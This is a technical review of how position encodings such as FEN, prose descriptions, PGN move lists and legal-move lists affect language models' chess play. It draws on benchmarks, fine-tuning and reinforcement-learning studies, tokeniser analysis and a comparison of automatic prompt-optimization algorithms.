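A model that already knows which moves are legal gains less from being given a list of them. *ChessArena* tested this knowledge by asking models for all the legal moves of the piece on a given square. Of the moves o3 listed, 98.5% were correct, and it found 98.5% of the legal moves. GPT-4.1 scored 89.3% and 92.1% on these two measures, and Qwen3-8B scored 14.1% and 18.8%. *ChessArena* concludes that only models above 90% on both can play effectively without a list.

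This explains only part of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as o3 on single pieces, yet 17.5% of its chosen moves were illegal without the list, and the list improved its play considerably. Finding a good move requires keeping track of all the pieces at once, so small errors can add up. The list also improved the move choices of some chat models and some reasoning models while worsening those of others of each type, so the distinction between chat and reasoning models doesn't explain the difference either.

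A list of legal moves may also discourage analysis. *ChessArena* found that chat models given the list often answered without any analysis. In its example, Qwen3-235B received a common opening position with the legal moves and replied only "e4e5". Without the list, it compared five candidate moves and chose to develop a bishop, which *ChessArena* considers better.

But the longer answer's analysis was flawed. Qwen3-235B rejected the standard move, recapturing a pawn with the knight, partly because it wrongly claimed that Black's queen could take the knight, when Black's own pawn on d6 blocks the queen's path. The example is good evidence that the list changed how much the model wrote, but weaker evidence that the extra writing improved its play.

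Skipped analysis can't fully explain GPT-4.1's results either. *ChessArena* has a "bullet" mode that forbids reasoning before the move, so the legal-move list can't displace any analysis. GPT-4.1 still chose a top-three move slightly less often with the list (25.0%) than without it (28.7%). The difference could again be due to chance, but it is about as large as in the mode that allowed reasoning.

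Copying is another possible explanation. A list puts about 30 moves right before the model's answer, most of them mediocre or bad. Language models tend to repeat what they have just read, so the list could make bad legal moves more likely along with good ones. In *ChessArena*'s 1,000 positions, GPT-4.1 performed about as it would have if the list had made it pick a random legal move 40% of the time. When the prompt is a game record, as in Dynomight's trials, the list also interrupts the record just where the next move should come.

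These explanations suggest trying a harness that lets the model choose a move first and shows the legal moves only if that choice is illegal. Strong models would then rarely see the list, and weak ones would still get it when they needed it. Comparing this harness with one that always shows the list would also help separate the list's effect on legality from its effect on the choice of move.

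## Single-position tests: FEN, prose descriptions and move lists

A full game tests a model's ability to read the position, choose a move, finish off a won game and follow the harness's instructions, all at once. Tests on single positions can separate reading the position from the other abilities. The tester writes the same position in two formats, asks the same question about both and compares the answers.

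### One position in FEN and in prose

Hu and colleagues made this comparison between FEN and English. They took 500 positions from rated Lichess games, each reached after 8 to 20 half-moves, and had a program describe every position by filling in a fixed template. One of the positions is:

```
r3kbnr/pppb1ppp/2n5/1B2p1B1/4P3/2P2N2/PP3PPP/RN1q1RK1 w kq - 0 9
```

The description generated from it runs as one paragraph, made up of these parts:

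| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Side to move | It's White's turn |
| White's pieces | King g1; Rook f1, a1; Bishop g5, b5; Knight f3, b1 |
| White's pawns | e4, c3, h2, g2, f2, b2, a2 |
| Black's pieces | King e8; Queen d1; Rook h8, a8; Bishop f8, d7; Knight g8, c6 |
| Black's pawns | h7, g7, f7, c7, b7, a7, e5 |
| Castling | Black retains the right on both sides, in one clause for each |
| Counters | Halfmove clock: 0, Fullmove number: 9 |

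Black has probably just captured White's queen on d1, and White's rook on f1 can recapture to level the material. A model that only counts the pieces would put White a queen behind. In the FEN, Black's queen and White's rook appear almost side by side, as `q1R`. In the description they are in separate lists, so the reader has to notice that both are on the first rank and that e1 is empty.

Each model evaluated every position twice, once in each form. It had to return White's chance of winning and a centipawn score from White's point of view, or an error message if it classified the position as illegal or could not evaluate it confidently. The models did not have to choose a move. The prompt allowed no text outside the answer, so five of the six models could not reason in writing first. The sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasons by default before it answers.

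| Model | Mean gap between FEN and prose (centipawns) | Pairs within 300 | Pairs further apart | Pairs with a mate score | Pairs with an answer missing | Mean error against Stockfish, FEN only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 36.2 | 441 | 0 | 0 | 59 | 130.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 48.1 | 487 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 112.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.4 | 472 | 19 | 5 | 4 | 113.9 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 121.5 | 465 | 31 | 0 | 4 | 188.6 |
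| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 260.6 | 299 | 115 | 9 | 77 | 200.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 476.4 | 271 | 124 | 0 | 105 | 532.9 |

The mean gap covers only pairs in which both answers were ordinary scores. Hu and colleagues chose the 300-centipawn limit, roughly the value of a knight or bishop, as a convention.

For the first four models, switching from FEN to prose usually changed the evaluation only slightly. Kimi's missing answers may be mostly due to technical problems, since rate limits and timeouts caused 455 failed calls across all its tests. Grok had no failed calls, so all 105 of its incomplete pairs resulted from refusals to give a score. In 102 of them, it evaluated one version of the position but not the other.

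Gemini's large gap is surprising, because a reasoning model should be able to convert one form into the other before evaluating the position. But Gemini differs from the other models in much more than its reasoning. Long chains of thought can also vary between runs, even with an identical prompt. Hu and colleagues ran each input only once, so they can't separate the effect of the wording from this variation. Sending the same FEN twice would have given them a baseline.

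The two prompts also differed slightly in their instructions, because only the prose version told the model to reconstruct the board mentally.

### How accurate the prose answers could be

Hu and colleagues compared only the FEN answers with Stockfish, so they don't report whether the models evaluated positions better or worse from prose. Their figures do set limits, though. If $S$ is Stockfish's score for a position and $E_F$ and $E_P$ are the model's scores from FEN and prose, the triangle inequality gives

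$$\Big||E_F - S| - |E_F - E_P|\Big| \;\le\; |E_P - S| \;\le\; |E_F - S| + |E_F - E_P|.$$

The same limits hold for the averages. GPT-5.1's mean error from prose must lie between about 64 and 160 centipawns, compared with 112 from FEN, and Kimi's between about 94 and 166. These limits are approximate because the two averages cover slightly different sets of positions. Grok's mean error from prose is between 57 and 1,009, so prose could have made its evaluations far better or far worse.

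The two answers also agree more easily in openings, where most positions are close to equal. A model that answered "+30" to everything would have a gap of zero and would often be nearly right. Hu and colleagues found larger gaps when they mirrored a position from left to right or swapped the colours, but their positions came from random play, which may account for some of the difference.

### Reading pieces off a FEN

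FEN takes some arithmetic to read. To work out that the knight in the example's rank `2P2N2` is on the f-file, a reader has to add 2, 1 (for the pawn) and 2, then go one square further. The prose description gives the square directly, so it should help models that are bad at this arithmetic.

*ChessArena* tested whether models could read a FEN with 200 questions that each asked which piece, if any, stood on a certain square. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Doubao-Seed-1-6-thinking answered every question correctly. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 98.0%, Qwen3-235B 80.5% and the small Qwen3-8B only 36.0%.

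Choosing a move requires the whole board, so a model that scores 98% on single squares can still misread many positions. If it misread each of 30 pieces independently 2% of the time, it would get the full position right only about 55% of the time. Real errors probably cluster in difficult positions, which would make the true figure higher. Such errors may still partly explain why GPT-4.1 chose an illegal move in 28% of *ChessArena*'s positions when it had no list of legal moves.

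In *ChessQA*, Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025) measured how much such reading errors lower models' scores. Their benchmark has 3,500 questions about chess positions, from listing legal moves to judging who is better. In one experiment they added a list of all the pieces and their squares to the FEN, whereas Hu and colleagues had replaced the FEN with a similar description. Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy rose from 14.5% to 23.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 24.1% to 31.0%. Changing the sample answers in the prompt moved the scores by less than 1 percentage point.

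Copying could explain at most 3 points of that gain, since 100 of the 3,500 questions ask for exactly this list of pieces. The rest suggests that these two models had learned more about chess than they could apply to a position given only in FEN. Wen and colleagues did not report the same experiment for stronger models, which have less to gain if they already parse the FEN correctly.

Even models that read FEN well depend on the string looking familiar. Hu and colleagues rotated 500 positions without pawns by 180 degrees, which puts White's pieces at the start of the string, where Black's normally stand. The six models returned no evaluation for 355 of the 3,000 inputs before rotation and 1,367 after it. In 818 of those 1,367 answers, the model wrote that one side had more than one king, although each side always had exactly one.

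This also limits what the comparison with prose can show. Hu and colleagues tested prose only on ordinary openings, where a FEN is easiest to read. Describing the rotated positions in prose would be a stronger test, because the template names each piece's colour instead of marking it with capital letters. If the complaints about extra kings disappeared, the problem would be in reading the FEN rather than in judging the position.

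### Rebuilding the board from a move list

A move list needs much more decoding than a FEN. Aidan Cooper's PGN2FEN benchmark, published in May 2025, tests this decoding directly by giving a model the moves of a game and asking for the final position as a FEN. Only an exact match counts, so an answer with every piece in the right place still fails if one move counter is wrong. According to Wen and colleagues, the benchmark shows that models fail to reconstruct the board over long games.

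*ChessQA* includes a shorter version of the same task. The model receives a FEN from the middle of a game and up to 15 further half-moves in UCI notation, and must write the resulting FEN. These questions make up 300 of the 1,100 in the benchmark's section on basic rules, where GPT-5 with reasoning scored 97%. It therefore answered at least 87% of these questions correctly, even if they account for all its errors in the section.

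Accuracy on short sequences is a poor guide to accuracy over full games, however, because errors accumulate. A model that updates the board with 99% accuracy at each half-move would still have the correct position in 86% of cases after 15 half-moves, but in only 45% after 80.

A model's ability to rebuild the board should determine how much it gains from a FEN. Let $r_F$ be the probability that the model has the right board when it reads a FEN, and $r_M$ the probability when it reads a move list. If it finds a good move with probability $q$ on the right board and $q_0$ on a wrong one, then

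$$\text{gain from FEN} = (r_F - r_M)(q - q_0).$$

For a model with $r_F = 0.98$, $q = 0.4$ and $q_0 = 0.1$, a FEN would add 11 percentage points to the share of good moves if the model could rebuild 60% of boards from the moves, but only 1 point if it could rebuild 95%.

*ChessArena*'s blindfold mode offers a rough test of this. Each model chose a move in the same 1,000 positions, once from a FEN and once from the game's move list alone. The table shows how often the models' moves were legal and how often they were among Stockfish's top three.

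| Model | Legal, FEN → moves only | Top three, FEN → moves only | Top three with a list of legal moves, FEN → moves only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71.6% → 72.7% | 29.3% → 20.2% | 25.9% → 20.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.4% → 77.3% | 18.2% → 18.9% | 26.1% → 23.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.7% → 66.0% | 16.9% → 13.7% | 26.7% → 26.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.2% → 75.3% | 17.0% → 17.2% | 24.9% → 19.9% |
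| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 82.5% → 44.6% | 23.7% → 10.9% | 32.7% → 22.7% |
| Doubao-Seed-1-6-thinking (reasoning) | 90.7% → 43.6% | 36.0% → 12.9% | 39.1% → 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 85.5% → 68.7% | 40.5% → 21.5% | 37.6% → 30.4% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 98.0% → 86.9% | 62.0% → 43.5% | 58.7% → 46.9% |

The reasoning models fit the prediction well. With only the move history, o3, which was best at staying legal without a FEN, played 30% fewer top-three moves. The drop was 47% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 54% for DeepSeek-R1 and 64% for Doubao, and their losses in legality followed the same order. DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao had particular trouble rebuilding the board when the conversation ran past 90 turns. They may sometimes have reached *ChessArena*'s limit of 16,384 tokens per answer.

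A list of legal moves partly made up for the missing FEN. Omitting the FEN lowered Doubao's score on the top-three measure by 23 points when the prompt had no such list, but by only 7 points when it did. A model can use the squares named in the list to check or repair the board it has rebuilt.

The chat models do not fit the prediction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B chose legal moves 9 and 11 points more often from the history than from a FEN, and their top-three rates stayed about the same. *ChessArena* found that chat models, apart from Claude, mostly continued from the last move in the conversation and seemed to be guessing. If so, they were continuing a familiar pattern of text without first rebuilding the board, and the formula doesn't account for that. GPT-4.1's moves from the history were legal as often as its moves from a FEN, but they were clearly worse.

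The blindfold results may also understate how well models play from a move list, because the moves were spread over a conversation that averaged 47 turns, whereas a PGN puts them in one block. In earlier experiments, gpt-3.5-turbo played much better when it received the game in one block.

### The advice against FEN

These results bear on advice that circulated among people who played chess with early chat models. In *Don't use Forsyth-Edwards notation (FEN) to play chess with LLMs*, Antonov recommends PGN, giving three reasons but no measurements. The first is that PGN includes the history and context of the game. The second is that PGN is easier to continue because it describes a game move by move, whereas a game in FEN would be a series of complete positions that differ only slightly. The third is that the web has many large PGN databases for models to learn from, while people use FEN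 mainly in engines and analysis tools.

The game's history alone is a weak reason to prefer a move list to a FEN, because the best move hardly ever depends on it. The argument from training data is stronger. It fits what OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4, and it explains why completion models such as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played their best chess from game records. These models mainly continue text, and a FEN lacks the sequence of moves that they are good at continuing.

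The evidence for FEN comes from newer models. *ChessArena* tested models from around the first half of 2025, and all four reasoning models played far better from a FEN. In full games run by Kolasani and colleagues, o4-mini also scored higher with FEN than with a drawing of the board. Results from chat models of that generation still give Antonov's advice some support, more for legality than for move quality. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, evaluated openings about equally well from FEN or prose, but did not test these models with move lists.

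A prompt can combine a FEN with the PGN moves, and GPT-4.1 chose more top-three moves with both than with the FEN alone. For a reasoning model, the safest prompt is probably a FEN, with the moves added if repetition matters. For a completion model, the evidence still favours a plain game record.

### From reading to playing

A model can read a position perfectly and still play it badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right piece in all 200 of *ChessArena*'s questions, but solved only 14.0% of the Lichess puzzles when given a list of legal moves. Maia-1100, a small network trained to imitate amateur players, solved 74.6%. GPT-5 with reasoning scored 97% on *ChessQA*'s questions about basic rules but 40% on judging positions, where guessing randomly among the five possible scores would get 20% right.

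Epoch AI (2025) found the same weakness with its own puzzles, which give the position as a FEN and have one best move according to Stockfish. When it published the benchmark in December 2025, no frontier model had reached 40%, though stronger models have appeared since. The leading reasoning models at the time could already read an ordinary FEN almost without error, so a better notation would have helped little with most of the puzzles they failed.

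Reading a position poorly doesn't rule out decent play either. In Witten's trials, Bing's chat assistant mostly suggested legal moves even though it couldn't always write out the position correctly. Such a model would fail PGN2FEN, which tests whether a model can state the board position. A model that continues game records may never need to do that.

Differences on single positions may also not show up in a rating. With a list of legal moves, GPT-4.1 chose a top-three move 26% of the time from a FEN and 20% of the time from the game's moves alone. In *ChessArena*'s full games with the same list, its rating was 1686 when the prompt included the board and 1699 when it played blindfold. Each rating has a 95% margin of about 100 points, so these results don't rule out a modest advantage for FEN.

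## Training studies: does the format gap close when the model is trained on it?

*When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024), a LessWrong post first published as *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, describes a chess experiment in which prompt format still affected the results after fine-tuning. People who measure what models can do often assume otherwise. They pick a reasonable prompt, fine-tune the model on good samples in that format and assume that another format would have given about the same result. This would make sense if a model played badly in a format only because it had seen too little chess written that way, since training on that format should then remove the gap.

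### One block of moves or alternating messages

The researchers gave the chat model gpt-3.5-turbo each game in one of two layouts. In the block layout, a single user message contained all the moves so far in SAN. In the turn layout, each move was its own message, alternating between the user and the model. Both layouts contain the same moves in the same order, but in the turn layout the markers that close one message and open the next separate consecutive moves, so the text never looks like an ordinary game record.

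The test positions came from about 6,000 human games on Lichess, 500 games between versions of Stockfish and 300 games by OpenAI models. The researchers stopped each game at a random point and sampled one move at temperature 1. Their main measure was the share of illegal moves. They also measured regret, which is how much worse Stockfish rated the model's move than its own. Regret was noisier, and they could compare models on it only in positions where all of them had played legally, which left out many of the hardest positions.

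Before any fine-tuning, gpt-3.5-turbo made illegal moves in about 5% of positions with the best prompts and more than 25% with the worst. The completion model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, given a PGN with Acher's original header, made illegal moves only 0.1% of the time as White and 0.25% as Black. The researchers changed the header's result line so that the model's side always won. At 5% per move, a model would get through 40 moves without an illegal move about 13% of the time, and at 0.25% about 90% of the time.

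Some small changes to the block prompt had large effects. Repeating the task after the move list helped a lot, while removing a request to play at a 2000 Elo level made little difference. Adding sample outputs hurt, although Dynomight's three examples had greatly helped GPT-4o. The samples here were moves without positions, and one, "aRxd3#", is not valid SAN (it should be "Raxd3#"). Either problem could explain the different result.

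Fine-tuning removed most of the variation among the block prompts. The five models trained on them also agreed with one another on the next move more than any other group did. But the models trained on the turn layout still made more illegal moves than the block models. They also agreed with the fine-tuned block models less often than untuned gpt-3.5-turbo did when given a block prompt. The same split appeared in regret, but less clearly. None of the fine-tuned models played legal moves as consistently as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

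### Would more training have closed the gap?

One commenter thought the post claimed too much, because gpt-3.5-turbo had probably learned from a huge amount of chess in one particular notation, and its trouble with another layout might be weak evidence about other tasks or models. The commenter would not have been surprised if the unusual layout needed many more training examples, but would have been surprised if it needed an enormous number. The post did not report how many examples the researchers used, how they set the learning rate or whether they repeated any runs. The commenter also suspected that OpenAI's fine-tuning service used a light form of LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

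A second commenter pointed out that small changes to a fine-tuning setup can greatly affect the result, whatever the format. The post now has the narrower title the first commenter proposed.

Chance differences between runs probably don't explain the gap, because the models' results differed by layout across several prompts of each kind. Too little training is a more plausible explanation. The researchers could have tested this by fine-tuning on, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples in each layout and checking whether the gap shrank.

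The training examples themselves may also have favoured the block layout. The researchers used best-of-N fine-tuning, in which a model typically proposes $N$ answers and then trains on the best one. If each proposal has a probability $p$ of being a good move, the probability of having at least one good move to train on is

$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

With four proposals, this is 94% for $p = 0.5$ but only 59% for $p = 0.2$. A layout that starts out worse could therefore also produce worse training examples. The post describes the training data as constant across layouts, but perhaps only the positions were the same. Training both kinds of model on Stockfish's moves would have ruled out a difference in the quality of the training examples.

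More training has a drawback of its own, though. A few hundred examples may show a model how to use what it already knows, but millions of examples can teach it chess. A good result after that much training says little about what the model could do beforehand. (Dynomight also tried fine-tuning on GPT-4o, but Willison (2024) found the results from prompting more convincing.)

### Reinforcement learning with different formats

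*Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared formats under reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and learns from their scores. The experiments used two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles. For each position, the model wrote eight answers, each with reasoning and a move. A chess network from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* scored each move by the player's estimated chance of winning after it.

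The training method, GRPO, compares the answers to the same prompt with one another. If $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, the standard version of the method gives that answer a weight of

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_8)},$$

and makes answers with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. Hwang and colleagues repeated the training with different prompts:

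| What they varied | Versions | Result after training |
|---|---|---|
| Position | FEN, PGN or both | Little difference |
| Move notation | SAN or UCI | Much better with SAN |
| Legal moves | Listed or not listed | No meaningful learning without the list |

Even with the best formats, the models levelled off at about 25–30% on 10,000 new puzzles that required the whole solution. Hwang and colleagues cite 66.5% for chess models rated 1800, and the network that scored the moves solved 95.4%. They also trained the models on 1,000 reasoning examples from o3 before the reinforcement learning. This made the models' reasoning more thorough but didn't raise the plateau, and Llama's accuracy fell.

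Hwang and colleagues conclude that the models had learned too little about chess in pretraining for reinforcement learning to build on. Before this training, the models they tested scored 0% when asked to update a FEN after one to five moves. This suggests that the models may have made so little use of the position that its format hardly mattered, which would be a less encouraging reason why FEN and PGN did equally well. With a FEN, a model doesn't have to reconstruct the board from the moves, but this helps only if it can use the board to find a good move.

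They may instead have relied on the list of legal moves. SAN marks captures, checks and checkmates, which are useful clues in tactical puzzles, and UCI does not. In one published example, a smaller Qwen model chose the checkmate "Qg7#" from its list after an explanation that made little sense. Hwang and colleagues suggest that SAN worked better because it was more common in the pretraining data. That may be true, but the marks could account for some or all of the difference. Removing the marks from the SAN list, or adding them to the UCI moves, would separate the two explanations.

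The failure without a list of legal moves may be partly due to the training method. If all eight answers for a position are illegal, they presumably get the same score for move quality, so the model learns nothing about chess from that position. In *ChessArena*, the newer Qwen3-8B chose a legal move only about 10% of the time without a list. At that rate, all eight answers would be illegal for about 43% of positions. For about two-thirds of the remaining positions, only one answer would be legal, and training would favour that move even if it was bad. Such a model has to learn the rules before it can learn which moves are good.

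The training ran for only 150 steps of 128 positions each, which is one pass through the 19,200 positions. The plateau therefore may not be the most these models could learn in any of the formats.

### Models trained on FEN and models trained on PGN

In 2023, Gwern described a clean test of the two encodings. Researchers would train one chess model only on FEN and another only on PGN, using the same games. Gwern expected the FEN model to be better, either by reaching a higher Elo or by not getting worse towards the end of the game. Gwern had been suggesting such experiments since about 2019, including a mixed format with a FEN inserted after every few moves.

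Junkin and Nathanson came closer to this test in 2025. They trained two small networks from scratch, one on PGN and one on FEN, using the design of Karvonen's 50-million-parameter PGN-trained model. They also fine-tuned a much larger Llama model on FEN.

| | Small PGN model | Small FEN model | Llama on FEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 50 million | 50 million | 1.3 billion |
| Already trained on general text | No | No | Yes |
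| What each token can draw on | Earlier tokens only | The whole position | Earlier tokens only |
| Training data | About 1 billion game records | Positions labelled with Stockfish's best move | Positions labelled with Stockfish's best move |
| Stockfish's best move chosen | 40% | Over 60% | 58% |
| Estimated Elo | 2000 as White | 2680 | 2630 |

Both FEN models were far stronger than the PGN model, but no two of the three differ only in encoding. The small models were trained on different data, and the small FEN model processed the whole board at once, while the PGN model read only from left to right. Llama also read from left to right, but it was 26 times larger, had already been trained on general text and received a list of legal moves with each position.

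Another weakness of the PGN data is that full-strength Stockfish played White in every game, against engines rated between 1200 and 3100. The PGN model lost all its games as Black, which lowered its overall rating to 1301, so its White-only rating of 2000 is the fairer one to compare. But if the model learned to predict both players' moves, as the training formula implies, about half of its training was on Black's often weaker moves, and even as White it had to split its limited capacity between imitating a very strong player and imitating weaker ones.

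The PGN model may have had an advantage because it probably trained on more moves. The two small models had the same batch size and number of training steps, but a game record contains dozens of moves to predict, whereas each FEN example contains only one.

Junkin and Nathanson also trained Pythia, a language model with 140 million parameters, on FEN. Pythia was much closer in size to the PGN model than Llama was, and like the PGN model, it processed text only from left to right. It won games only against the six weakest of the 11 Stockfish levels and lost heavily overall. So the FEN format was not enough to make a fairly small left-to-right model strong, although Pythia's training used smaller batches than Llama's and may have been less effective.

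These results support Gwern's prediction but don't show how much of the difference comes from the encoding. Junkin and Nathanson provide the Elo comparison that Gwern wanted, but it isn't based on the same games. They also don't report whether the PGN model's moves got worse late in the game, which would be the clearest sign that it had trouble keeping track of the board. A cleaner test would convert every position from one set of games into FEN and train the same left-to-right network on each version, with the same moves to predict. Each model would need several runs, because Junkin and Nathanson had the resources for only one run of about three weeks per model.

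Results can vary a lot even among models trained on FEN. In *Complete Chess Games Enable LLM Become A Chess Master*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) trained ChessLLM, another FEN model, with 3 billion parameters, on pairs of FENs and best moves. They argue that FEN suits language models better because its length stays about the same, whereas a PGN grows with the game, but they did not train a PGN model for comparison. ChessLLM chose the best move 40% of the time, about as often as Junkin and Nathanson's PGN model. The two studies used different positions and engine settings, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

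ChessLLM's reported rating of 1788 also looks too high. The model played 100 games against each of Stockfish levels 0, 1 and 2, with up to ten attempts to find a legal move, and scored 66%, 59.5% and 30.5%. If each level's rating is taken as the midpoint of its given range, these scores imply ratings of about 1510, 1570 and 1500 under the Elo formula.

Llama improved greatly with training in a format it initially handled badly. Before training, it chose Stockfish's best move in 0.6% of positions, which is worse than picking at random from the legal moves in its prompt. Afterwards, it chose the best move in 58% of positions, and 99.9% of its moves were legal. It trained for 200,000 steps on batches of at least 128 positions, which makes at least 25.6 million positions, over 1,300 times as many as Hwang and colleagues used. It must have learned a lot of chess during that training, so its final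 strength doesn't show how well the original Llama could have played with a better prompt.

### How a tokeniser splits the board

A tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, can make a position harder to learn from. Junkin and Nathanson found that neither Llama nor Pythia learned successfully with its usual tokeniser, which merges some neighbouring pieces. Llama's, for example, turns "pk", a black pawn next to the black king, into a single token. They made every character a separate token and replaced each digit in the FEN with that many dots, so that `r1bqk2r` became `r.bqk..r`. Training was then stable, but because they made both changes together, their result doesn't show which one mattered more.

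*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* uses dots in the same way, which gives every board exactly 64 characters. The same place in the text then always refers to the same square. Counting from 0 and leaving out the slashes, character $i$ describes the square on

$$\text{rank } 8 - \lfloor i/8 \rfloor, \qquad \text{file } (i \bmod 8) + 1.$$

An ordinary FEN doesn't have these fixed places.

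An ordinary tokeniser doesn't always prevent learning. Zhang, Han and colleagues describe no special treatment of the FEN, yet their model, ChessLLM, chose legal moves in 99.1% of test positions after training on 500 million tokens. Its tokeniser may split FENs more evenly, or Junkin and Nathanson's models may have failed partly for another reason.

Tokenisation could also distort tests on unusual positions. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found that models did worse on such positions. It suggests that a tokeniser may compress a common FEN into familiar tokens but split an unusual one into tokens the model has rarely seen. Some of the poor results might then reflect trouble reading the position rather than trouble choosing a move. The study did not measure the size of this effect, and it argues that a flexible reasoner should be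 able to work through the characters anyway.

Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, took tokenisation into account when choosing a board format. They tested an ordinary FEN, a FEN with spaces between its characters and an ASCII board on Qwen2.5 before training it, and the three formats gave similar scores. But the untrained model played so badly that even a large difference in readability might not have shown up. They chose the ASCII board after looking at the model's answers, partly because the tokeniser split it more evenly. This is how Qwen2.5's tokeniser splits two rows of one FEN:

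| FEN row | Tokens | Squares covered by each token |
|---|---|---|
| `PPP3PP` | `PPP`, `3`, `PP` | 3, 3 and 2 |
| `R4RK1` | `R`, `4`, `RK`, `1` | 1, 4, 2 and 1 |

Three of White's pawns share one token and two share another. The rook on f1 shares a token with the king, but the rook on a1 does not. The model therefore has to learn that `R` and `RK` both contain a rook, and that the single token `PPP` covers three squares. Adding spaces separates the pieces, but then a space and a digit take two tokens, while a space and a letter take one.

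The ASCII board has a smaller flaw of the same kind. When a row ends with an empty square, the tokeniser merges the final dot with the line break, but it keeps a final pawn separate. In the position above, the merge happens in the bottom row but not in the row of pawns. Dionisopoulos and colleagues noticed the problem too late to change their training data. They recommend putting a space before each line break.

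Dionisopoulos and colleagues trained only on the ASCII board, so their study can't show whether training would have made one format better than the others. But it does suggest that two of the obstacles Hwang and colleagues encountered can be overcome. The model used UCI moves and got no list of legal moves in the task where it had to choose its own move. It was first trained on tens of millions of tokens, mostly chess, including engine-chosen best moves and lines of play. Reinforcement learning then improved its moves further. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model outperformed gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open reasoning model, on several chess tasks, but did poorly in full games against o3.

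## Automatic prompt search on chess puzzles

Automatic prompt optimization uses a program to search for a better prompt. The program tries a prompt on problems with known answers, scores the replies, changes the prompt and tries again. Unlike fine-tuning, this doesn't change the model's weights, so it also works on commercial models whose weights are secret.

In October 2026, Timothée Lesort and colleagues tested six such algorithms in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*. If $x$ is a position, $y$ the right move, $p$ the prompt and $\theta$ the model's fixed weights, each algorithm looks for

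$$p^* = \arg\min_p \sum_{(x,y)} \ell\big(f(x;\theta,p),\,y\big),$$

where $f$ is the model's answer and $\ell$ is 0 for the right move and 1 for any other. No algorithm can try every possible text, so they differ mainly in how they come up with new prompts.

### The puzzles and the starting prompt

Lesort and colleagues took 1,118 puzzles from Lichess, rated from 400 to 2800. They used half for the search and kept the other 559 for the final test. Puzzles rated below 2000 needed one or two moves from the solver, and harder ones needed three to five. They gave the model each position in a puzzle separately, and it had to produce the expected move every time. Any other move counted as a failure, even if it also won.

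Every search started from the same instruction: "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." The harness added a FEN, the side to move, the legal moves in UCI notation, and a request for one move in JSON, without reasoning. The algorithms could rewrite the instruction or add examples, but they could not change how the prompt presented the position. Lesort and colleagues chose FEN after preliminary trials, so their results don't show whether a PGN or a board drawing (which changed o4-mini's results in full games) would have worked better. The starting instruction was also deliberately minimal, so a gain over it doesn't show that the search beats a careful hand-written prompt.

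The study used eight target models, most of them cheap, with reasoning set to low where possible. One of them, Jev 1.13, picks one of the listed moves instead of writing text. A ninth, stronger model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, wrote new instructions for the algorithms that needed them. Each algorithm ran three times on each target model, except SIMBA, which could not run on Jev. The study cost about $800.

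### Examples, instructions or both

All six algorithms are available in DSPy, an open-source library for building and tuning prompts.

| Algorithm | What it changes | How it finds new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| BootstrapFewShot | Examples | Collects training puzzles that the model solved and adds others with their answers |
| Random search | Examples | Repeats this with different sets of puzzles and keeps the set that scores best |
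| COPRO | Instructions | Has a second model write variants, then refines the ones that score best |
| GEPA | Mainly instructions | Has a second model read feedback on failures and rewrite the prompt, keeping several prompts that do best on different puzzles |
| SIMBA | Both | Looks for puzzles that the model solves only some of the time, then adds a solved one as an example or a rule drawn from the attempts |
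| MIPROv2 | Both | Drafts instructions and sets of examples, then uses earlier scores to decide which combinations to try |

Lesort and colleagues list GEPA as changing both parts of the prompt, but DSPy's *BootstrapFewShot family* calls it an instruction optimizer. According to the same guide, BootstrapFewShot, one of the two example-only methods, adds up to 16 examples, at most four of them solved by the model, and returns the new prompt without checking that it beats the old one. Random search, the other, includes the prompt with no examples among its candidates, so it can reject examples altogether.

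In many tasks, an example that the model solved also includes the model's written reasoning. In these chess puzzles, it includes only a move, which must match the answer key. The solved examples therefore differ from the others mainly in being easier for the model.

GEPA and SIMBA also learn from written feedback. After a legal but wrong move, the feedback was an instruction to look again at checks, captures, threats and replies. *GEPA* (2025), which introduced the first of these methods, reports that the method beat GRPO, the reinforcement learning method Hwang and colleagues used, by 6% on average across six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer trial answers. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the original MIPRO, which beat other optimizers on five of seven tasks.

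### Which models improved

The table gives the average share of test puzzles solved. A star marks a statistically significant gain over the original prompt, and the token counts show how much each model wrote per move with that prompt.

| Model | Tokens per move | Original prompt | BootstrapFewShot | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 12 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.9% (SIMBA) |
| Jev 1.13 | none | 7.3% | 7.9% | 9.3%* (GEPA) |
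| Qwen3.8 27B | 15 | 8.5% | 9.5%* | 10.4%* (GEPA) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 11.6% | 11.1% | 12.3% (GEPA) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 | 14.5% | 14.6% | 16.3%* (GEPA) |
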